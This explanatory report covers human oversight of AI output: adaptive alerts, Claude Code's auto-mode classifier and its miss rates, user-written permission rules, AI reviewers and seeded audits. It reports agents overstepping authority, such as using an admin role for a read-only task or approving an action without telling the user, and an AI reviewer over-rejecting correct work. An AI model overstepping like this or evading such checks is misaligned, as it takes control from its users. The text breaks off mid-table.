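ContextBuddy, a tool for investigating possible computer intrusions, adapts to the alert instead of the person. An analyst deciding whether network traffic is an attack may have dozens of measurements to look through. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) sorted these into categories, such as the number of data packets, their contents and the information in their headers. The tool learns which categories analysts consulted in past investigations and selects those likely to be useful for a new alert.

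The researchers had no suitable records from real analysts, so they trained the tool on the choices of simulated ones. They then tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Participants classified four alerts with all the information, four with only the tool's selection, and four with a selection they could change. They saw evidence for and against each type of attack, but the tool did not recommend an answer.

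| Result | All information | Selection only | Selection they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% (34 of 52) | 86.5% (45 of 52) | 65.4% (34 of 52) |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Correct on harmless traffic that resembled an attack | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Correct on attacks that resembled something else | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

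This is the clearest result in favour of showing people less. The selection made them faster and more accurate, and they could not have saved time by accepting an AI answer because they were not given one. But seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from alerts about harmless traffic that resembled an attack, and each person saw only one such alert in each condition. A different choice of alerts could have produced a much smaller benefit.

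The disappointing results for the changeable selection don't prove that giving users control is harmful. Participants always did this part last, in a session of 90 to 120 minutes, so they may have been tired. Several said that switching between the full information and the selection felt like consulting two versions of the tool. When the two disagreed, beginners had little basis for choosing between them. An experienced analyst might recognise which measurement was misleading and benefit from the option.

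The tool also cannot detect when an unusual attack requires evidence that past analysts seldom looked at. If it leaves out the decisive measurement, someone who sees only the selection can't find it, however carefully they check. The option to see everything is therefore worth keeping, even though it did not help these beginners.

### Shorter alerts when seconds count

In some jobs, people can't stop to read for two or three minutes. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested spoken alerts in a task where problems appeared within seconds of each other. The 114 participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any number that became dangerous. Before each scene, which lasted about 17 seconds, a briefing warned them of either roughly 75 or roughly 30 per cent of the problems to come.

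One voice assistant announced every problem in full and in order until its speaking time ran out, with alerts such as "drone 3, battery low". The other adapted its alerts to what the briefing had covered. If the listener already expected drone 3's battery to fail, it could say only "battery low" and use the time saved to announce something else.

The short alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average, and the full ones 2.8 seconds. People responded about half a second sooner after a short alert began, although they needed 0.6 seconds longer after it ended to work out what it meant. They failed to find any problem that the alert could refer to after 4.7 per cent of short alerts, compared with 2.1 per cent of full ones.

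That measure understates how many problems people missed when a short alert covered several, because finding any one of them counted as success. When "battery low" could refer to three drones, people found each problem only 72.7 per cent of the time. But a single full alert would have identified only one of the problems, so the short alert could still help people find more overall.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of brevity, because the assistant used short alerts for problems the listener probably expected. People might have found those problems faster even with full alerts.

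Across the whole task, people with the adaptive assistant found 85.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 78.5 per cent for those who heard everything in full. Surprisingly, the adaptive assistant helped more when briefings had covered few of the problems, raising detection from 74.5 to 86.0 per cent. With fuller briefings, detection was 85.7 per cent rather than 82.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

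The main reason seems to be which problems each assistant announced. The adaptive assistant mentioned 94.1 per cent of the problems missing from the briefings, and the other mentioned 38.3 per cent. The other assistant often repeated what listeners already knew, and it ran out of speaking time before announcing the last problems in a scene. A simpler system that gave full alerts but put unexpected problems first might have had some of the same benefit.

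The experiment shows that people can understand and act on short alerts, but not whether they would notice a false one, because both assistants' alerts were always true. People responded to more than a quarter of both short and full alerts before the assistant had finished speaking. Responding this early is useful if the alert is true, but it leaves little opportunity to check whether it is.

The adaptive assistant also did not give people a more accurate overall picture of the drones after each scene. One participant said that each problem "was forgotten as the next came up". A nurse who has to brief the next shift would need a record of the alerts as well as quick warnings.

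### One alert at three levels of detail

A designer can avoid guessing how much each person needs by offering the same alert in stages. Suppose that an AI system reports possible sepsis in a patient whose blood pressure seems to have fallen suddenly:

| Stage | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| One line | "Bed 12: possible sepsis, based mainly on blood pressure of 84/50 at 14:10. Repeat the reading by hand." |
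| Evidence screen | The last six blood pressure readings, with the pulse and temperature at each time. The previous pressure was 118/72 and the pulse has not changed. No blood test results have arrived since morning. |
| Full record | The complete charts, laboratory reports, notes and drug history, with the monitor's log and every risk score the software has calculated |

The first line states the claim and the fact to check, so a nurse who reads nothing else can still verify the reading. If the new pressure is normal, the alert no longer has its main evidence, although the patient may still need attention for other reasons. The evidence screen shows facts that count against the alert and what information is missing. A doctor can use the full record to investigate a disagreement, for example by checking whether the cuff reported a fault at 14:10.

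Shortening the explanation saves reading time but doesn't make the check itself faster. If the manual check takes two minutes, cutting the explanation from 30 seconds to five reduces the total by only 17 per cent. The explanation is most useful if it saves the nurse from searching for what to check.

VArify, a system for food scientists who need to check a chatbot's answers, uses a similar structure. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) designed it after watching five students read an answer first and then look for evidence that matched it. VArify first shows a summary of the evidence and a diagram that links foods, chemicals and diseases. Users can open a group to see individual links, then open a link to read an excerpt from the scientific paper behind it. The answer appears only after they tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed the evidence.

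In one session, a researcher doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The excerpt from the source showed that scientists had injected curcumin into the blueberries as an experimental treatment. A summary could easily have repeated the mistake. VArify also lets users correct how it interprets their questions. Another search had produced few results because VArify had interpreted "heart disease" as pulmonary heart disease, a narrower condition. Correcting this brought up more relevant evidence.

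The evaluation involved only six people with food-science experience and had no comparison group. Lee and colleagues did not measure how long checking took or whether people caught more errors, so it is unclear whether showing detail in stages improves verification or just spreads the same work over more screens. Two of the six sometimes overlooked the tick box, and one found the delayed answer confusing.

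The opening summary is also a risk because an AI model writes it. It can leave out or distort the evidence, and users who trust it may not open the rest. Similarly, the sepsis software might give blood pressure as the main reason for its alert when the real problem is an incorrect laboratory result. The nurse may then repeat the pressure reading, confirm it and stop looking. If the missing fact is neither in the retrieved evidence nor known to the user, nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

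### When the software misjudges the user

Das and colleagues knew what their participants had learned because they had written the briefings, but a hospital's software has to infer what each user knows. It might treat a patient's low blood pressure as known to a senior nurse because the reading has been in the record since morning, although she has only just started her shift. A short alert that would be clear to a colleague who knew about the reading could then leave her looking for the wrong problem.

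Job experience is also a weak guide to how well someone will check an AI system's work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people with more experience of AI agents did not find more defects. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They still favour adapting explanations, but put more weight on getting users to verify the output themselves.

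Software may also wrongly treat haste as a preference. Someone who closes every explanation within two seconds might already know the case or might have six other alerts waiting. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute blocks. After working with the timers, participants kept working quickly in later blocks without them. Software that learned from this behaviour would record a preference for speed, although participants had only adjusted to a deadline that no longer applied.

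If the software treated fast answers as a sign of expertise and showed those users shorter explanations, they would have less to read and would answer even faster, which would seem to confirm the assumption. A safer design would let users choose a shorter view for a limited period, such as one busy shift, and then restore the usual view. It would also keep any change based on speed separate from judgements about skill, because a fast answer can come from an expert or from someone who has stopped checking.

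The most serious mistake is to hide a fact that would change the decision. For example, hiding the cancellation notice from the Kenwood principal would have been unsafe regardless of her estimated expertise or available time. An alert should therefore always show, even to a user in a hurry, whether it is still active, what evidence counts against it and what will happen if the user accepts it. Software can adapt the remaining detail to the user and the time available.

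## Which approvals should people no longer be asked for?

Some approval prompts can be removed rather than explained better, because nobody needs to see them. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 requests in a day and a programmer has 20 minutes to review them, which gives her six seconds for each. If software decided 190 of them, she would have two minutes for each of the other ten. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers typically took more than half a minute to judge a request when the prompt contained the facts they needed, so six seconds is far too short and two minutes should be plenty.

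This argument assumes that the software picks the right ten requests and that the programmer uses the extra time to check them.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with automatic review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search files go ahead without review, as do actions the user has allowed through narrow rules, such as running a code formatter. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can inspect and reverse them later using version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

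The classifier is an AI model. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about the actions it has flagged. It compares each action with the user's instructions but doesn't receive the agent's justification. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier caught an agent trying to use a role with full administrative control when its task was to set up read-only access to billing data.

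When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to answer, it ends the session.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The full process blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones, whereas the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent. On 52 real actions that were dangerous and went beyond what the user had authorised, the full process missed 17 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the quick decision alone. The second stage avoids many needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

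In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

Most of the classifier's blocks may well be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, a PPV of only 17 per cent. People would probably develop alert fatigue if they had to deal with every block. But the agent deals with most false alarms itself by trying something else, so false alarms take computing time and very little human attention.

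### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* records that the company released auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers in March 2026. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the same would apply to most Claude apps on these plans from the following week. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code. Organisations that use a special configuration for US health privacy law still start in manual mode.

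Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). But people who adopted the mode early may already have been more productive.

### What happened in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A score of 7 meant harm as serious as deleting rows from a live company database. Actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. Auto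 mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because users chose their own mode. Programmers might have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where serious damage is possible, and used auto mode for experiments. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

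The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety software flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3 per cent. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rate would be 2.4 per cent. Auto mode would look much safer only because the software had flagged more of its harmless sessions. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in either mode.

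Other differences could have made auto mode look worse than it is. For example, its sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do something harmful in each one.

To compare the two modes, researchers could randomly assign willing users to one or the other, count serious harm in all their sessions, and hide the mode from whoever grades the harm. Anthropic could have done this during the rollout by changing the default for a random half of users first.

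Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. Its engineers also accept that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. But the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were also in manual mode, so turning the prompts back on does not guarantee a careful check.

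### Rules that users write in advance

People could decide in advance what an agent may do, instead of relying on a classifier. A user might let an assistant add calendar entries but never let it delete anything, and software would apply these rules without asking again. Yan tested this idea in the August 2026 experiment on email and travel errands. In the main sample, 34 people approved or refused every action, and 44 had an automatic reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. Another 35 wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

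| Result | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked a share of the unrequested actions that was 20.1 percentage points lower than for people who approved every action, and 14.5 points lower than for people with automatic review. The second difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

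The rules gave little protection because most of them only postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 unrequested actions, the "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules turned 199 into prompts, of which people approved 133. So people had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

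Choosing "ask" was understandable, because the four categories were very broad. The assistant had to pay for a ride to the airport, but it also tried to buy a lounge pass that nobody had requested. "Never" would have blocked both purchases, and "allow" would have permitted both. For private information, however, "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions, because none of the required ones involved it. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for this category, perhaps because they couldn't know in advance what the assistant would need.

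It is less clear why people with their own rules approved so many of the prompts. The people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never", which would leave more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this can't explain why the group blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, even counting those their rules blocked automatically. Writing their own rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment did not test this, though all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

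Yan initially assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited more for the rules group alone. The gaps were slightly larger among the people recruited first, so the later recruitment does not seem to explain the result. However, the errands were simulated and the session took about 11 minutes, so people had little reason to think hard about their rules. The experiment shows that broad rules with an "ask" option can fail, but narrower ones might work better.

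### Did fewer prompts make people stricter?

The automatic reviewer in Yan's experiment performed very well. It settled eight of the 18 actions, all of them required, and referred the other ten to people, including all seven unrequested ones. People spent an average of 12 seconds on each of those prompts, compared with eight seconds in the group that saw every action, but they approved slightly more of the unrequested actions than that group did.

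The result does not support the second assumption, that people will check the remaining requests better. The extra time does not prove that people read more carefully, because the eight actions that the reviewer settled may have been the quickest to judge. Similarly, at Johns Hopkins, removing many drug alerts did not make prescribers more responsive to the alerts that the hospital left unchanged. However, one short session cannot show what would happen to a programmer whose prompts fell from 200 a day to ten.

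### Better rules

Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from people's answers. If a user repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, the assistant could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. Because repeated approvals can come from habit, the offer should show examples of what the rule would allow, and the user should have to confirm the rule.

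For actions that users can reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown before the assistant acts, so the user can cancel. The user could also undo the action afterwards. Users would not have to click "yes" for every harmless action, but this protects only people who are watching the screen or who notice the mistake later.

Even a firm rule works only if the software recognises which actions it covers. Yan separately tested an AI model that sorted tools into categories based on their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. The tests deliberately included ambiguous tools, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

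### Control over the automatic reviewer

Users may have little say over an automatic reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial products often force users to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that offers little transparency or control. For example, with the "Needs approval" setting on, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In the case the paper describes, it created an email draft. Users could prevent this only by removing the chatbot's access to the tool.

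Claude Code's auto mode offers more control, because users can switch it off or write "ask" rules that force a prompt for particular actions. They can also tell the classifier which code repositories and web domains to trust, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. But many users may never change the default settings, and those who don't will depend on Anthropic's judgement about what is dangerous.

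In the blog post *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objects to relying on AI for protection because its decisions are not fully predictable. Willison would rather run agents in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where fixed rules limit the files and network connections they can reach. A sandbox makes many approvals unnecessary, because an agent can't delete a customer database that it can't reach. However, Anthropic's engineers point out that people have to configure a sandbox for each new capability and that tasks needing network access break the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't check whether the user wanted an action that its rules permit. Claude Code can use a sandbox together with the classifier, so that the sandbox limits the damage when the classifier makes a mistake.

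### Mistakes that nobody sees

When an automatic reviewer wrongly allows an action, no prompt appears, and the user may find out only when something breaks. A programmer who carelessly approved the same action would at least have had it on the screen, and might remember it in time to limit the damage. An organisation that uses automatic review therefore has to examine a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed, just as a security team has to sample the alerts a filter removed.

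Outside testers can also find misses. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test auto mode with simulated attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so the figures don't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. A company that updates its reviewer should therefore repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

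### When an AI reviewer is too suspicious

An AI reviewer can also reject too much good work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to review restaurant recommendations from another AI system. In each of 19 tasks, a customer had several requirements, such as low prices and good service, and the recommended restaurant either met them all or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the evidence always included a customer review that showed the failure. The researchers varied the trace, a description of how the recommending system had supposedly checked its answer.

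One might expect a confident trace to make reviewers careless, but it made them more suspicious. When the customer reviews did not show which restaurant they described, moving from no trace to a detailed one reduced misses from 1.4 per cent of flawed recommendations to zero. It also raised false alarms from 39 to 60 per cent of correct recommendations. Chen and colleagues worked out what this would cost for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed:

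| | No trace | Detailed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors among 500 flawed recommendations | 7 | 0 |
| False alarms among 500 correct recommendations | 195 | 300 |
| Total cost if each mistake costs 1 unit | 202 | 300 |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 15 units | 300 | 300 |

The detailed trace prevents seven misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is far higher when errors are rare. If one recommendation in 100 were flawed, and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

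Labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name reduced the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. In three of the five models, false alarms still rose as the trace became more detailed. The false alarm rate changed much less in the other two, both versions of Claude, so an organisation should test the model it plans to use.

These error rates come from restaurant recommendations, where the decisive evidence was always present, and they don't predict how often a reviewer will wrongly block a command. But Anthropic also found that its classifier performed worse on dangerous actions when it saw the agent's messages and the results of earlier steps. Both findings support giving an automatic reviewer the user's request and clearly labelled evidence, without the agent's account of its own work.

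Sending only uncertain cases to people would also miss most of the mistakes made by the model that raised the most false alarms in the experiment. That model reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Another model's confidence was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected a recommendation, so it would be a more useful signal.

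### Sorting approvals by consequence

The decision to ask a person for approval should depend on whether someone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, how uncertain the software's output is, and whether the person has information that the software lacks.

If an action is easy to undo and could do little harm, the software should let it run and keep a record. If the harm could be serious and the action clearly goes beyond the user's request, the software should block it. A prompt is most useful when an action could do serious or permanent harm and the person can determine whether the action is right but the software can't. If the person can't either, a prompt makes them responsible for the decision without improving it. The software should then find someone who can, test the action in a sandbox, or not take it.

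| Proposed action | Why the case differs | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | Version control can restore the old text | Run it and record the change |
| Publish an internal report on a public website to get round a failed upload | Others may copy it within minutes, and nobody asked for publication | Block it and tell the agent to find another way |
| Delete a database labelled "old customers" | The loss could be permanent, and only its owner may know whether anyone still uses it | Ask the owner |
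| Run an unfamiliar program from the internet | The user may know no more about it than the software does | Test it in a sandbox, or block it |
| Disconnect a laptop that may be infected | An analyst can reconnect it quickly, but a delay could let the infection spread | Disconnect it, then alert an analyst |

The same action can belong in different rows depending on where it happens. Disconnecting an office laptop is a minor inconvenience, but disconnecting a computer that controls a patient's ventilator could be fatal. An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, someone has to notice a wrong deletion within that time.

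The software should also consider the combined effect of a series of actions, because steps that each look harmless can do harm together, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example.

The software should ask for approval before the most serious permanent actions, those that justify a hard stop, even when it is confident that the user has consented. The user is the best person to correct a mistake about their own consent.

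People can also contribute more by reviewing an agent's plan than by reviewing each command. A user may not understand a line of shell script, but they know whether they wanted the agent to reorganise a folder or empty it. This may be one reason Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands. Approving a plan does not make every later step safe, so the software still has to check each action against the approved plan.

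## How can an organisation or a regulator tell whether a check took place?

When software asks a person for a decision, it usually records the answer, who gave it and when. An organisation can easily collect this record and show it to an auditor, but it is the same whether the reviewer studied the evidence or clicked straight through. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes how this can happen at a large US health insurer. An AI-assisted system may produce thousands of recommendations a day, for example to deny a claim, each with a confidence score. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the batch. The system then records a name and a timestamp, even for a case that nobody opened.

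The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with a commercial interest in persuading insurers to keep better records, and it contains no data on how common the practice is. It also cites a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet* for the observation that having a person in the process often reassures people more than it protects them.

### Why agreement rates say little

Managers who distrust signatures may look at how often reviewers agree with the AI. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of which are wrong. Reviewers with very different habits could produce these results:

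| Result | Checks every case perfectly | Rejects 3% at random | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | About 29 | 0 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same agreement rate, although the random one misses almost every mistake. A careful reviewer can also have a rate of 100 per cent if a small batch contains no mistakes. A sudden change is more informative. If a reviewer's agreement rate rises from 95 to 100 per cent in the week that the queue doubles, a manager should find out why.

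### Is there enough time to check?

An organisation can work out whether a full check is possible before it measures anyone's work. Suppose an insurer's software produces 2,000 recommendations a day for three reviewers, who each work seven hours. Together they have 21 hours, or 75,600 seconds:

75,600 ÷ 2,000 = 38 seconds per case

An hour of breaks and meetings for each reviewer would cut the average time available per case to 32 seconds. If a proper check takes four minutes, the three reviewers can check at most 315 cases a day, or 16 per cent. The insurer would need 20 reviewers to check all 2,000.

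The average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. If they spend ten seconds on each of 1,900 cases, they have more than nine minutes for each of the other 100. This may be sensible if they choose the right 100, but the insurer should then claim 100 checks a day instead of 2,000.

Reviewers don't necessarily choose the riskiest cases to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to look for errors in 82 exam answers graded by an AI system, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to find undeserved points, or making sure borderline answers got a fair grade. But they also liked to concentrate on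 answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, where a second opinion may be least needed.

A regulator can do the same calculation if it knows the number of cases, the number of reviewers and their hours. The result can show that reviewers had too little time to check every case fully, but it can't confirm that they did so, because reviewers with plenty of time may still click through cases without checking them.

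### Auditing real cases

The most direct measure of a review process is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. To estimate it, an organisation needs to know which recommendations were wrong. One way to find out is to have a specialist reassess a random sample of past cases without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The organisation can then count correct overrides, incorrect overrides and missed errors separately.

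The audit sample has to include cases where reviewers accepted the AI's recommendation. An insurer that audits only overrides will learn how many of them were mistakes, but the audit will never find a wrong denial that a reviewer let through. Appeals reveal only some of these denials, because a wrong denial that the patient doesn't appeal looks like a correct one in the records.

The auditor also needs the evidence as it stood when the reviewer decided. According to Knight, most insurers can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a case, but far fewer can show the exact data, rules and recommendation from that moment. Suppose a reviewer correctly accepts a denial in March because the patient's policy appears to have lapsed, and the insurer corrects the policy dates in April. An auditor who sees only the corrected file in May will wrongly count the March decision as a missed error.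 The problem is real, although CureIS has an interest in making this argument. Saving a copy of what was on the reviewer's screen would solve much of it.

### Evidence opened, time and workload

Audits are slow, so organisations may also want measures that they can collect automatically, such as whether a reviewer opened the evidence. Opening a medical record doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, but someone who approves a denial without opening the record can't have compared the two, unless the screen already showed the relevant facts.

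Time per case has a similar use. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, it was a better guide than confidence, but in Spillner and colleagues' study the fastest answers were right most often, probably because people answered easy cases quickly. An organisation should therefore compare times only between similar cases, and look most closely at times too short for anyone to have read the evidence.

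It should also break the results down by workload and time on the task. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, explains that people watching for rare targets often get worse at spotting them within the first 30 minutes. It cites a study of airport baggage screeners whose detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

An overall figure can hide this decline. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors in quiet periods and 60 per cent in busy ones, and a third of the errors arrive in busy periods, they catch 80 per cent overall. A manager who sees only the 80 per cent won't know that the busy periods need more staff.

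### How airports use seeded tests

Seeded tests avoid the main difficulty with audits, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. Airports have used them for many years to test the people who examine X-ray images of baggage. They call the method *threat image projection*. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked for cabin baggage at a European airport:

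1. The airport kept two libraries of about 1,000 X-ray images each, showing guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items from several angles.
2. While a screener examined passengers' bags, the software sometimes added one of these images to the X-ray of a real bag, at a random position. It did this for 2.9 per cent of bags.
3. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the system immediately revealed whether it had planted one.
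4. If it had, the screener examined the same bag again without the false image. If it hadn't, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.
5. The system recorded each planted image as caught or missed. The airport could then calculate the share that each screener caught.

Screeners know that the system tests them, but not which bags contain a false image. The European Union requires extra training for anyone whose score falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

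The tests may also help people pay attention. Real bombs are extremely rare in baggage, and people are more likely to miss a target that seldom appears. False images give screeners something to find and immediate feedback when they find it.

### Do the scores predict real detection?

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79 per cent of these items, and those who did better on the false images also did better in the covert tests. For a screener whose score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of catching a real item were about 1.5 times as high, which would mean catching about 85 per cent instead of 79.

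So the scores give some indication of how people perform on real objects. They are less useful for predicting how many threats a screener will catch, because people found a larger share of the false images than of the real items. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90 per cent should not be expected to detect 90 per cent of actual threats. They also cite an earlier study that found a moderate link between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

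Every screener received the false images, so the comparison doesn't show that the images made anyone better at the job. An airport would have to compare covert-test results with and without the images to find out.

### How many tests does each person need?

A score based on a few tests depends heavily on luck. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the score is 80 per cent, but the reviewer's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent.

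Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If the images were difficult enough, about 100 tests per screener were sufficient for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 per cent of the variation is real and 30 per cent is random error. This is adequate for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a low score can have consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training.

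A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, predicts how reliability rises when the number of tests grows by a factor of *k*:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability]

If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, 200 tests give 1.4 ÷ 1.7 = 0.82, and 400 give 2.8 ÷ 3.1 = 0.90. An organisation that wants to discipline people for low scores therefore needs far more tests than one that is only comparing two departments.

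The insurer with 2,000 recommendations a day could easily run this many tests. Each reviewer handles about 667 cases a day, so planting errors in 2.9 per cent of them would give about 19 tests a day, or 100 in just over a working week. At the same rate, a nurse who receives ten alerts a day would need almost a year to complete 100 tests. A hospital could combine the results for a whole ward, but it would learn little about any one nurse.

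### When the tests become too easy

Seeded tests can lose their value as people get used to them. Over the four years of the airport study, the average score rose above 90 per cent. Most screeners were then near the top of the scale, so their scores no longer distinguished them well, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to know the images. The airport said it replaced at least 10 per cent of the images every year, so a screener could see some of the same ones for years. The researchers suggest replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

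Some tests are also easy to recognise. Buser and colleagues cite a survey in which screeners judged about a third of the false images at one airport to be unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images could make the method less effective. An older paper, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners have to find.

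Another weakness is that the score counts only the threats people catch, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100 per cent. The airport could not reliably detect this, because its system recorded only how many other bags each screener rejected. Many of those rejections were correct for a different reason, such as an oversized bottle. Some systems for checked luggage instead show prepared images of complete bags, including some without any threat, so an airport can count false alarms as well as misses.

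### Testing people who review AI output

The insurer could adapt the method by using closed cases on which several specialists agree. In some, it would replace the AI's recommendation with a wrong one and make sure the medical record contains the evidence to show the error. In others, it would keep a correct recommendation to measure how often reviewers reject good advice. It would mix both kinds into the ordinary queue, at busy and quiet times, and tell reviewers afterwards what they missed.

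The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones. Reviewers might catch every denial with an impossible date of birth and still miss one based on a misreading of a doctor's notes. The software also has to stop a planted recommendation from taking effect. Anthropic, for example, displayed a dangerous command that could not run.

Some seeded tests would be too dangerous to run. A false sepsis alert could take a nurse away from a patient who needs her, and a false gun alert could send armed police to a school. Omnilert could still test its monitoring staff with recorded footage, as long as their answers could not reach a school or the police.

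Testing those reviewers would cover only one step, even if they passed. The three officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert would have passed such a test, but it would not have shown that the principal could miss the cancellation. Buser and colleagues make a similar point about airports, where the false images test only how people read X-rays, while covert tests can also cover searches by hand. A school system would need a drill that checks whether the cancellation of an alert reaches everyone who can call the police.

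### How people can game each measure

Once a measure affects people's pay or reputation, they have a reason to improve the number without improving the check, much as doctors find ways around a hard stop.

| Measure | How people can game it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
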